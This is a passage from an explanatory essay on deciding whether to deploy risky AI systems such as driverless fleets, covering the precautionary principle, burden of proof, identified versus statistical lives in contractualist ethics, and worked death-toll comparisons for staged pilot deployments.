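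Suppose the city's target is no more than 90 road deaths a year, and it tries the rule "avoid any option with a credible chance of missing the target." The rule excludes the fleet, which might kill 130 people, but it also excludes human drivers, who kill 100. A ban on the fleet therefore fails the consistency test.

The city could require stronger evidence before ruling out an option, such as at least a 25% chance that it will miss the target. The rule would still exclude human drivers, who are certain to miss the target, but would allow the fleet, which has a 20% chance of missing it. Precaution would then require the city to deploy the fleet.

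The city could also look for another option. Suppose the experts think the flaw would cause deaths only on wet roads, which account for a fifth of the city's driving and a fifth of its road deaths. The city could park the fleet whenever it rains and let human drivers take over. Human drivers would then kill 20 people a year in the rain, and the fleet would kill 40 in dry weather.

| Option | Deaths without the flaw | Deaths with the flaw | Expected deaths |
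|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fleet in all weather | 50 | 130 | 66 |
| Fleet in dry weather only | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The dry-weather fleet meets the target even under the original rule and has the lowest expected toll. If putting a safety driver in every car would also meet the target but cost more, efficiency favors keeping the cars parked when it rains. The example relies on two favorable assumptions, that the experts know where the flaw would appear and that enough people keep their own cars for rainy days. But it shows that consistency is useful, because a rule that forbids both the new system and the ban gives the city a reason to look for a safer way to use the system.

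Steel's rules don't set the city's target. If the target is at most 110 deaths a year, human drivers meet it and the fleet might not, so a ban is consistent with the rules. A city that chooses such a target has already decided to tolerate its current road deaths, and it should have to defend that decision openly.

### Who has to provide the evidence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes putting the burden of proof on a company as requiring it to show safety up to some threshold, which can be short of certainty. If the city demands 275 million miles without a death, the requirement amounts to a ban, since the company can't drive that far without deploying. If the city asks only for a lower expected toll on the best available evidence, the new fleet passes.

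Some philosophers argue that regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, because wrongly restricting a harmless chemical usually does less damage than wrongly allowing a toxic one. In the city, a false alarm does more harm, because rejecting a sound fleet leads to 50 unnecessary deaths a year, while approving a flawed one leads to 30. For the rival fleet, the figures are 50 and 900, so the city should worry much more about missing a flaw there.

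The best argument for putting the burden on companies is that it gives them a reason to find things out. A company that may sell its product until someone else proves it dangerous can be better off not knowing, as Arcuri pointed out in 2007. Suppose a test for the hidden flaw costs $10 million and a repair costs $50 million. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the expected cost of testing is

$10 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $20 million.

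If the company skips the test, it has a 20% chance of facing recalls and lawsuits later. It saves money by not testing unless it expects these to cost more than $100 million. Banning sales without the test removes that incentive.

But a company that must prove its product safe has a reason to hide bad results and to design tests it expects to pass. The regulator should therefore require companies to announce their tests in advance and report all the results. Arcuri suggested sharing the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to restrict a product has to offer some evidence of serious harm, and the company has to supply information about it. This seems to suit the city better than putting the burden on one side, because people who want to keep human drivers are also defending something dangerous.

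The United States requires regulators to approve some products before they are sold, but not others. A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates and seeks recalls when defects appear.

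Drug regulation can delay good treatments, while vehicle regulation can leave the public to discover faults, as happened with Waymo's cars in construction zones. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA plans to define the driving skills that automated vehicles need and create tests for them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants the rules finished before President Trump's term ends. Meanwhile, the agency is trying to get more driverless cars on the road, partly by dropping rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal.

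The drug model suits MAI-DxO better than it suits driverless cars, because researchers can compare MAI-DxO with ordinary care in a trial before hospitals rely on it. No trial of driverless cars before deployment is likely to be large enough to measure deaths. Regulating the cars after deployment is reasonable as long as a recall can stop the harm, but a recall wouldn't work for an AI model that anyone can download.

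### The principle in AI policy

Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognize the importance of the precautionary principle for large-scale risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. They agree to consider current trends in research and adoption when identifying these risks, so they should plan for dangers that today's models don't pose. They also agree to assess each model before releasing it, with scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

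This is much closer to Rio than to a ban. It also fits the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which call for weighing the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Sunstein considered those guidelines mostly sensible.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law, together with the human right to life. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the size of the risk, but don't think that excuses inaction. Even if they are right about the law, a duty to reduce the risk could mean anything from mandatory testing to a ban, and governments would still have to compare the dangers of each.

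Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want developers and governments to "err on the side of safety" by setting limits on dangerous capabilities with a margin for error. Toxicologists similarly set limits for people by taking a dose that was acceptable in animals and usually dividing it by 100. It is harder to know what a hundredfold margin would mean for an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

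A public statement sets the heaviest burden of proof by calling for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on how to do it safely. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the statement's signatories.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call the most extreme version of the precautionary principle "simply bad policy" because regulation can do more harm than the danger it addresses. They accept in theory that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit, but doubt that this supports restrictions in democracies, because authoritarian states would probably continue their research and because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They would rather have governments build up the expertise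 and legal powers to regulate later if necessary.

These are versions of Sunstein's objection, and they work well against a rule based only on the dangers of AI. They are weaker against Steel's version of the precautionary principle, which would also require evidence that a restriction creates a serious danger of its own. Winter and Bullock prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is a reasonable starting point for a diagnostic tool, but a poor guide to a technology that could cause human extinction, because nobody would survive to record the rule's failure.

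The policy analyst Dean Ball worries, in the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, that early rules are hard to change later and could bring about the outcomes they were meant to prevent. Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, but supports its successor, SB 53. If Ball is right, a badly designed law can be as hard to withdraw as a badly designed fleet, and that should count against the law under Steel's consistency test. A legislature could reduce the danger by making early rules expire unless it votes to renew them, although an expiry date would give companies a reason to wait the rules out.

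## Statistical lives and identified lives

A *statistical life* is one that people expect to be lost in a group, without knowing whose it will be. An *identified life* is that of a particular person who will die or has died. People tend to do more for identified people, which could distort a decision about whether to deploy a driverless fleet, because people will know whom the fleet killed but not whom it saved.

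### How strong is the effect?

The economist Thomas Schelling described the contrast in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, many strangers will send small donations. But if hospitals will get worse without a new tax, and a few more patients will die as a result, hardly anyone will give money. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) argues that this tendency leads societies to favor treatment over prevention.

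Schelling's two cases differ in many ways, so in 1997 the psychologists Jenni and Loewenstein tested four explanations. People might care more about the girl because they have vivid details about her, because her death is certain without help, because they judge her case after the danger has struck, or because they can save everyone in her "group" of one. Only the last got clear support. By that logic, saving two people out of 100 seems a smaller achievement than saving one out of one.

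In 2003, Small and Loewenstein tested whether people give more to an identified victim even when they know almost nothing about the victim. In a laboratory experiment, participants who kept their money could share it with participants who lost theirs. They gave more when a draw had already decided who lost than when the draw was about to happen, although they learned nothing about the loser in either case. In a field experiment, people gave more to a housing charity if it had already picked the family to help than if it would pick one later from the same list.

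A 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found a much larger difference. They gave people $5 and then asked for donations to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics gave $1.14.

Later work suggests the effect is usually much smaller. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference. A general preference for identified victims is therefore probably weak, at least among people deciding how much to donate. None of these experiments measured how people in a city react when a machine kills someone whose photograph is on the news.

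### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to federal investigators. But its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

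Newspapers around the world printed Herzberg's name. Human drivers killed more than 6,000 pedestrians in the United States that year, about 17 a day, and most of those deaths got little attention outside the victims' families and towns.

Before a city approves a fleet of self-driving cars, the people it would kill and the people it would save are all statistical. Afterwards, only the people it kills can be identified. Better records might not fix this, because there may be no fact about who would otherwise have died. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, points out that if a harm depends on a chance event and we prevent the event, nothing ever settles who the victim would have been. If the fleet replaces a driver who might have skidded on a wet night, nobody can say which pedestrian, if any, he would have hit.

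This makes it hard to see a ban on a good fleet as a wrong against anyone in particular. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare, 2012) gives examples of wrongs with a particular victim, such as ignoring someone's SOS. A city that bans a fleet hasn't ignored anyone's SOS, even if 50 more people die every year as a result.

The fact that we can identify Herzberg may explain the reaction to her death, but it doesn't count against deploying driverless cars. In a typical rescue, the identified person is still alive and the decision could save her. Herzberg was a statistical life when Uber sent the car out, and by the time the public knew her name, nobody could save her. Anyone deciding whether to let the tests resume was choosing between statistical lives, so even people who would give priority to an identified person in danger had no such reason to stop the tests.

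Her death did provide other reasons. It was evidence of a serious fault, which would have been just as serious if nobody had ever learned her name. She also had grounds for complaint against Uber, because it put her in danger mainly for other people's benefit.

The people who might benefit from deployment can also be identified. Suppose a hospital patient is dying of something her doctors can't diagnose, and MAI-DxO might be able to. She is an identified person, while any patients the system might later harm are statistical. Giving priority to identified lives would favor letting her doctors use it.

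### Does a known person have a stronger claim?

People give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, and *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels 2012) notes that they also think they have stronger obligations to them. The philosopher Johann Frick defended a version of this view in 2015, using an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines in detail. A miner is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save an expected two lives, but Frick thinks we should rescue the trapped miner.

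He compares people one at a time. If there were only one other miner, we would save the one facing certain death rather than lower the other's risk by two percentage points. Adding 99 more miners doesn't give any of them a stronger claim.

The argument relies on *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory. It holds that an action is right only if it follows from principles that no individual could reasonably reject, and that each person can object only on their own behalf. Small complaints therefore can't add up to outweigh a large one. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon concludes that we should help him however many viewers are watching.

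Rüger objects that Frick's argument doesn't show that being identified matters in itself. The trapped miner, who happens to be identified, has priority because his claim is stronger than anyone else's. When everyone's claim is equally strong, the argument gives no reason to favor an identified person.

The argument also goes too far when the numbers are large. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses Frick's own version of the case with a million other miners, in which rescuing one man would lead to 20,000 deaths. Frick accepts that we should then make the mine safer instead, and he appeals to people's well-being as a separate moral reason. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, replies that we would then need an account of well-being on which many deaths outweigh one but no number of headaches outweighs a death. Such an account could settle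 these cases by itself, which would make Frick's theory of individual complaints largely unnecessary.

Solidarity is another possible basis for rescuing known people. *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (2015) finds it more promising than contractualism, though of limited use for deciding how to spend health budgets. Solidarity may explain why a town should dig for a trapped miner whatever the cost. It is much less useful to a city choosing between two kinds of traffic, because the people endangered by either kind belong to the same community.

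### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists disagree about when to measure a person's complaint. *Ex ante* contractualists look at her prospects before anyone knows what will happen, so a small risk of death gives her only a small complaint. *Ex post* contractualists look at what happens to people in the end, so if we know that somebody will die, that person's complaint counts in full, even though we don't know who it is.

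Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise protects the child completely, so about 1,000 children will die.
- Vaccine 3 protects everyone except 1,000 known children whose genes make it useless to them.

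On Frick's ex ante view, Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3. Rüger shows why with a scale on which a healthy life is worth 10, life with one paralyzed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Each child's expected value is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better than both others, because dying is worse than losing the use of a leg.

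Frick's answer seems right for vaccines. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick Vaccine 2, and it would be strange if that choice became wrong once a million children were in the same position. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) uses this kind of reasoning against ex post theories in general, arguing that it is a mistake to reject the action that is best in expectation for each person.

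The ex post view does better in an example that Suikkanen takes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. One of 100 laborers is certain to step on a buried mine unless you remove it, but going out to do so would give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each laborer has a 1% chance of being injured, so on the ex ante view his complaint is a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. That seems wrong, because one of them will certainly be maimed, and his injury will be just as bad even though nobody knew beforehand who he would be.

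Rüger's own counterexample has a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. If he shoots at the one weak box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, flying glass will disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. When we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Then each hostage expects

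- 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box;
- 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

Frick's theory now implies that we should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger thinks contractualists should find this alarming, because one person loses her life to spare 25 others a minor harm. This is a strong objection to the ex ante view as a form of contractualism. Someone who already thinks many small harms can outweigh a large one will find it less troubling.

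Another worry about the ex ante view is that it seems to allow a city to pick victims by lottery. Suppose a city plans to let a company test very dangerous cars in one randomly chosen district, and the plan improves everyone's prospects before the draw because the tests would make later cars safer. Frick would block this by requiring each stage of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time. After the draw, residents of the chosen district face a much higher risk than other people, so they can object even though the lottery was fair.

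A problem with the ex post view is that its conclusions can depend on the size of the population. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a finger, and a treatment that would prevent this but expose each person to an independent 1-in-40-million risk of death. The chance that somebody dies is about 63% if the state's 40 million people are treated, and about 1% for a county of 450,000. An ex post contractualist might therefore let every county use the treatment but forbid the state from using it, though each resident's risk is the same in both cases. By the same reasoning, a national regulator might have to ban a car that every city could rightly approve.

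### Luckless and doomed victims

Steuwer tries to repair the ex ante view by asking whether a victim's fate is already settled. A *doomed* victim is certain to suffer the harm, even if nobody knows who she is, and Steuwer counts her complaint in full. A *luckless* victim had a real chance of escaping the harm, so Steuwer treats her complaint as weaker the less likely the harm was.

Steuwer retells a wartime story, which may not be true, about an Allied air base in the Pacific where pilots had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under one plan, half the planes would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return. The other half could then have stayed on the ground, and twice as many pilots would have lived. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks it did so because the plan would have doomed particular pilots, whereas the existing missions left everyone some chance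 of surviving.

Steuwer's distinction matters for a fleet with a blind spot. Suppose engineers know that the software has trouble recognizing either cyclists or motorcyclists, but not which. The city then knows that deploying the fleet will greatly increase the danger for one of the groups, even though a cyclist's risk may look acceptable when averaged over the two possibilities. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that, in policy generally, a person's prospects can depend on how we describe her. Here, "a cyclist" has a 50% chance of being in the endangered group, while "a member of the group the software has trouble recognizing" is certain to be in it. Steuwer would use the second description, which seems right, because averaging hides a conflict that the city knows about.

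Steuwer's view is weak because it depends on whether the world contains real chance. Rüger doubts that the world does, and thinks a moral theory shouldn't depend on the question. If everything that leads to a crash is already determined, every road victim is doomed, including those whom human drivers will kill. Deaths on both sides would then count in full, and the theory would lead to much the same recommendations as the ex post view.

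Suikkanen repairs the ex post view instead. He lets people object to the risk they lived under as well as to the harm they suffered. A child who loses the use of a leg to Vaccine 1 can complain about the leg and about having faced a 100% risk of losing it. If risks count for enough, these complaints together can outweigh the complaint of a child who dies after facing a 0.1% risk, and Vaccine 2 becomes the right choice. But Suikkanen doesn't say how much risks should count. He points out that some version of his theory will match any plausible view about when to favor the larger group, which makes the theory hard to refute but also means that a city can't use it to decide which view to adopt.

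### The same expected loss

Many people who reject priority for identified lives think that only the expected number of deaths matters, and not how those deaths are spread across possible outcomes. Steuwer calls this principle "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss." He tests it with three imaginary dangers, each of which gives 40 million Californians a 1-in-40-million chance of dying:

| Danger | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
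|---|---|---|
| A giant roulette wheel that kills exactly one person | 1 | 100% |
| A separate gun aimed at each person, which will probably not fire | 1 | 63% |
| A gas that will almost certainly be harmless but could kill everyone | 1 | 1 in 40 million |

Ex post contractualists need a way to handle cases in which there might be no deaths. In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka proposes discounting complaints by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, rather than by each person's own chance. Steuwer argues that the gas hardly matters to an ex post contractualist who discounts this way and refuses to add complaints together, even though the gas and the wheel have the same expected death toll.

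The same problem arises with a bad update to a fleet. An update with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people has the same expected toll, one death, as a fault certain to kill one person. On this kind of ex post view, the complaint against the update would be only a thousandth as strong. Most regulators would surely worry at least as much about the update, so a theory that gives it so little weight is a poor guide to decisions about shared software.

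Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, rejects the principle for a different reason. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Both options have the same expected loss. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because contractualism requires us to justify our actions to actual people. The person in front of the gun certainly exists, but if the box is empty, there is nobody in it whose complaint could justify firing the gun.

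A driverless car could face a similar choice if it had to swerve toward either a pedestrian or a tent that might be occupied. But Zameska accepts that the argument still seems to favor destroying the box when it has a one-in-six chance of holding 100 people. He regards this as a general problem with contractualism's rule against adding up complaints. It is also a good reason not to program a car to follow the argument. In the city's choice between human drivers and the fleet, the distinction would rarely matter, because the residents facing either danger all exist.

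### When cyclists lose and everyone else gains

Suppose the city now knows that the new fleet would kill 66 people a year instead of 100, with no remaining uncertainty about a hidden flaw. But the fleet is worse than human drivers at predicting what cyclists will do. Of the city's million residents, 50,000 cycle and, for simplicity, use no other transport.

| | Cyclists | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
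| Residents | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deaths a year with human drivers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Deaths a year with the fleet | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Risk per 100,000 with human drivers | 20 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Risk per 100,000 with the fleet | 32 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

If only the total matters, the city should deploy the fleet, which saves 34 lives a year. Frick's ex ante theory implies that it shouldn't. The fleet raises each cyclist's risk of death by 12 in 100,000, while refusing it would deny everyone else a reduction of only about 4 in 100,000. Each cyclist therefore has a stronger complaint than any other resident, even though the other residents outnumber cyclists 19 to 1. Frick could still approve the fleet by appealing to well-being, as he does with the million miners, but the cyclists' complaints would no longer decide the matter.

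The ex post view favors the fleet. People will die whatever the city does, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and Scanlon allows numbers to break such ties. Rüger warns against treating an expected number of deaths as certain. In Frick's original mine, for example, the chance that at least two of the 100 miners would die is only about 60%. But here the gap is large enough that the fleet would almost certainly kill fewer people in any given year. Suikkanen's version probably favors the cyclists, because a cyclist killed by the fleet can object both to dying and to having lived with the highest risk in the city.

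The theories agree if the fleet lowers everyone's risk of death equally, from 10 to 6.6 per 100,000. The fleet will still almost certainly kill someone, but its victims will be unlucky, and more people would die without it.

They disagree again if one victim is doomed. Suppose one resident has an unusual wheelchair that the software will never recognize, and a car is certain to kill her within the year. Her death is one of the 66, but nobody knows who she is. The table compares the verdicts, assuming all the other victims are luckless.

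| Theory | Everyone's risk falls | Cyclists' risk rises | One unknown resident is doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| Ex ante (Frick) | Deploy | Refuse | Deploy |
| Ex ante, doomed victims count in full (Steuwer) | Deploy | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ex post | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

Steuwer's verdict in the last column is very hard to accept, because 34 more people would die each year to avoid dooming one. Francis describes a similar choice between saving one known person and saving 800 people whom a lottery will select from eight million. Francis notes that Steuwer seems willing to defend saving the one, and thinks this can't be right even if being doomed has some moral weight.

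The ex post view gives the same answer as counting deaths here only because both options involve deaths. Suppose instead that a fleet would kill 101 people a year rather than 100 but prevent 5,000 serious leg injuries. Each resident would face an extra one-in-a-million risk of death and a 0.5% lower risk of a serious leg injury, a trade most people would probably accept. Frick's theory would allow the fleet, but an ex post theory that settles ties by counting deaths would not.

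The city may not have to choose between these theories in the case of the cyclists. It could keep the fleet off the main cycling routes. Suppose cyclist deaths then stay at 10 a year and other deaths fall to 58. The total is 68, only two more than with full deployment, and no group is worse off than before. Accepting two more deaths seems reasonable to avoid putting cyclists in greater danger for other people's benefit. The company would also have a reason to improve its software so that it could use the remaining streets. The restriction would be much harder to defend if it led to 20 additional deaths instead of two.

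### How people would spread the risk

Driving software also distributes risk on ordinary trips, because moving away from one vehicle often means moving closer to another. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people in Germany to choose one of 99 positions for a driverless car between two other road users. The middle position minimized the chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

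On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash so that any crash would be likely to kill fewer people. The shifts were modest, with the car moving about nine positions when the passengers went from one on each side to five against one. The results were much the same when participants imagined riding in the driverless car themselves, so they were willing to take on some extra risk to protect strangers. In earlier studies of unavoidable crashes, by contrast, people preferred to ride in cars that would protect them no matter what.

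Between a car with one passenger and a cyclist, participants left the cyclist slightly more room, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the other car held four or five people, because participants then moved toward the cyclist less than they moved toward a car with one passenger. Greater vulnerability can't easily explain this, since a crash would kill everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the extra room could be justified because cyclists impose less danger on others.

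These answers don't fit a theory in which only the number of deaths matters, since the cyclist got some extra protection. They fit even less well with giving cyclists a veto, because participants put the cyclist at greater risk to protect a full car. But participants were moving a car on a screen, which put nobody in danger, and Krügel and Uhl excluded more than half of the 4,104 participants for failing at least one of two comprehension questions. The survey also asked about only a single moment in traffic. A cyclist might accept a car passing slightly closer to protect a family of five, and still object to a policy that put her in more danger every day.

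## Staged deployment: releasing a little in order to learn

*Staged deployment* means releasing a system to a limited extent, measuring the results, and then widening, holding or withdrawing it. For example, a city that can't decide between banning a driverless fleet and allowing it everywhere can start by letting in a few of the cars. In this example, the compromise doesn't always lead to the fewest expected deaths.

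### A 10% pilot over ten years

Suppose one year of use at any scale would reveal whether the new fleet has the hidden flaw. The company can't repair the flaw, but the city can withdraw the cars at once and go back to human drivers.

In a pilot, the fleet does 10% of the city's driving for a year. Human drivers kill 90 people while doing the rest, and the fleet kills 5 if it is sound or 13 if it is flawed. The expected toll for that year is

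0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 103 = 96.6.

After that the city knows whether the fleet is sound or flawed. A sound fleet takes over all the driving and kills 50 people a year, but if the fleet is flawed, the city withdraws it and human drivers kill 100. The expected toll is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 deaths a year, or 540 over the remaining nine years.

| Policy | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
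| Keep human drivers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Release everywhere, never withdraw | 66 | 594 | 660 |
| 10% pilot, then the right decision | 96.6 | 540 | 636.6 |
| Full release, then the right decision | 66 | 540 | 606 |

The pilot leads to about 31 more expected deaths than full release because the city learns the same thing either way. The pilot avoids 27 deaths in the first year if the fleet is flawed, but leads to 45 more if the fleet is sound, which is four times as likely. Most of the protection comes from being able to withdraw the cars, which saves an expected 54 lives under full release.

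The pilot is still far better than a ban. Even if the experts thought a flaw was 99% likely, the expected toll with a pilot would be about 998 deaths, slightly below the 1,000 from human driving. The city would risk about 3 additional deaths in one year for a small chance of saving 50 lives a year for nine years.

### When the pilot wins

Under these assumptions, full release is better than the pilot whenever the fleet is expected to cause fewer deaths in the first year than the 100 that humans would cause. With a 20% chance of a flaw, full release is no longer better if the flaw would kill more than 300 people a year.

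The rival fleet, with its 10% chance of killing 1,000 people a year, is well past that point. Over ten years its expected toll is 640 deaths with full release and 599.5 with a pilot. The pilot figure is slightly lower than the new fleet's best figure of 606, although the rival looked much worse when the city could not change its choice later. If a city can catch a bad fleet while it is still small, it should give more weight to the chance of getting a good one.

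Slower learning widens the gap between the two policies, whichever is ahead.

| Fleet | Time until the truth is known | Full release | 10% pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fleet | 1 year | 606 | 636.6 |
| New fleet | 3 years | 618 | 709.8 |
| Rival fleet | 1 year | 640 | 599.5 |
| Rival fleet | 3 years | 820 | 698.5 |

But a pilot often produces evidence more slowly than a full release, because its cars drive fewer miles. If a full release would expose the rival's flaw in one year and a pilot in two, the pilot's expected toll rises to 649, and full release is slightly better again.

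A pilot is also easier to end. Once residents have sold their cars and bus companies have laid off their drivers, the city may need years to replace a full fleet. For the new fleet, a pilot is the better choice if withdrawing after a full release would take about five years longer than withdrawing after a pilot. The case for starting small is much stronger for deployments that can't be withdrawn at all.

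### Manski's diversified treatment

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Manski (2009) argues for partial release even when nobody will learn from it in time. He imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone left untreated. One of two drugs works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same drug, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each drug to half the people, half are certain to live. If infections come in two waves, splitting the first wave also shows which drug works, so everyone in the second wave survives.

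For a choice between a familiar treatment and a new one, Manski uses minimax regret to set the share of people who get the new one:

share = (U − W) / (U − L).

W is the known welfare under the familiar treatment, and U and L are the best and worst welfare the new one could achieve. With deaths counted as negative welfare, the city's share is (−50 + 100) / (−50 + 130), the same 62.5% as before. Over ten years, that share leads to about 619 expected deaths, which is between the totals for the pilot and full release.

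Manski recalculates the share as results arrive. In his example, students complete 2.7 grades on average in the four years after middle school, and a new summer program could change that average to anything from 0 to 4. The school district first assigns (4 − 2.7) / 4, or 32.5%, of students to the program. After a year, 90% of them have passed the first of the four grades, so the program's average must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to 40%. It then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Manski points out that no year's students are sacrificed for later ones, because each share is the minimax-regret choice given what the district knows at the time.

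Manski notes that drug trials usually give a new drug to two or three thousand people, often measure something like cholesterol instead of heart attacks, and end in approval or rejection. He would let companies sell a limited amount of a new drug while long-term trials continue, raising the limit as the evidence improves, until regulators make a final decision. *Adaptive Licensing* (2012) also proposes approval in steps and criticizes the idea that an experimental drug becomes fully vetted at the moment of licensing.

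Healthcare Economist objects that if a drug works, it is hard to justify limiting sales, and if it may be harmful, there is no reason to sell it. But nobody yet knows which is true, and the same argument would rule out most trials. The blog's practical objections are better. It argues that insurers probably wouldn't pay for a partly approved drug and that longer trials would make drug development even more expensive.

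Manski accepts that diversification fails when one person's treatment affects everyone else. His example is carbon emissions, where a government can set different rules for different households but all of them share the same climate. A driverless fleet confined to one district mostly endangers people in that district. But if an AI model can help someone attack a power grid, giving it to only a tenth of its potential users makes an attack less likely but doesn't reduce the damage an attack would do.

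### When to widen and when to stop

Many people will want to end a pilot after its first death. One commenter on Schneier's post wrote that, roughly speaking, researchers stop a drug trial if at any point more people have died on the treatment than in the comparison group. That rule would end many good trials. Suppose a self-driving fleet is twice as safe as human drivers and covers the same distance. The fleet has a one-in-three chance of causing the first death and, in a long trial, a 50% chance of having caused more deaths than the human drivers at some point.

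Statisticians avoid this by setting boundaries in advance. Suppose a committee will review a trial five times and wants no more than a 5% chance of declaring a benefit or harm that isn't real. Under Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule, the committee stops the trial at any review where a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur by chance less than about 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule instead sets this limit at about 1 in 200,000 for the first review and raises it to about 4% by the last, so chance results early on almost never end the trial. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and they may also stop a trial that is unlikely to show an effect.

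The city also needs to distinguish between ending a pilot and refusing to widen it. In the 10% pilot, a sound fleet kills 5 people a year and a flawed one 13, so each death multiplies the odds of a flaw by 2.6, and each month that passes roughly halves them. Three deaths in the first month would raise the chance of a flaw from 20% to 69%. Widening the pilot then would be a mistake, because full deployment would kill about 105 people a year in expectation. It would also be a mistake to end the pilot for good, because keeping it at 10% would lead to about half an extra death a year in expectation, while ending it would give up a 31% chance of finding a fleet that saves 50 lives a year.

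To minimize expected deaths, the city should withdraw the fleet at the end of the year if the fleet has killed 11 or more people. Under this rule, the city would withdraw about 1% of sound fleets and keep about a quarter of flawed ones. If the city stops measuring after this decision, these errors add about 18 expected deaths over the next nine years and bring the pilot's total to 655, hardly better than releasing the fleet everywhere and never withdrawing it. So the city should keep measuring after it widens the release. A 1% pilot would be much less useful, since even a flawed fleet would have a 27% chance of killing nobody that year.

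### A stage that can't change anything

If a pilot's results can't affect the next decision, the pilot only delays deployment. Suppose the city runs the 10% pilot and then releases the fleet everywhere regardless of the results. The expected toll is 96.6 + 9 × 66 = 690.6, which is higher than if the city had released the fleet everywhere on the first day.

A stage is worth having only if the city decides beforehand what it will measure and which results would make it expand or stop the deployment. The city also needs honest reports and the power to withdraw the cars. Capping the number of vehicles isn't enough. In July 2026, Reason reported that NHTSA had given the robotaxi company Zoox a two-year exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially, after an earlier stage of free demonstration rides. The cap and the end date limit the possible harm, but a plan for oversight to "evolve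 as Zoox's technology advances" doesn't specify what crash rate would lead NHTSA to raise the cap or end the exemption.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

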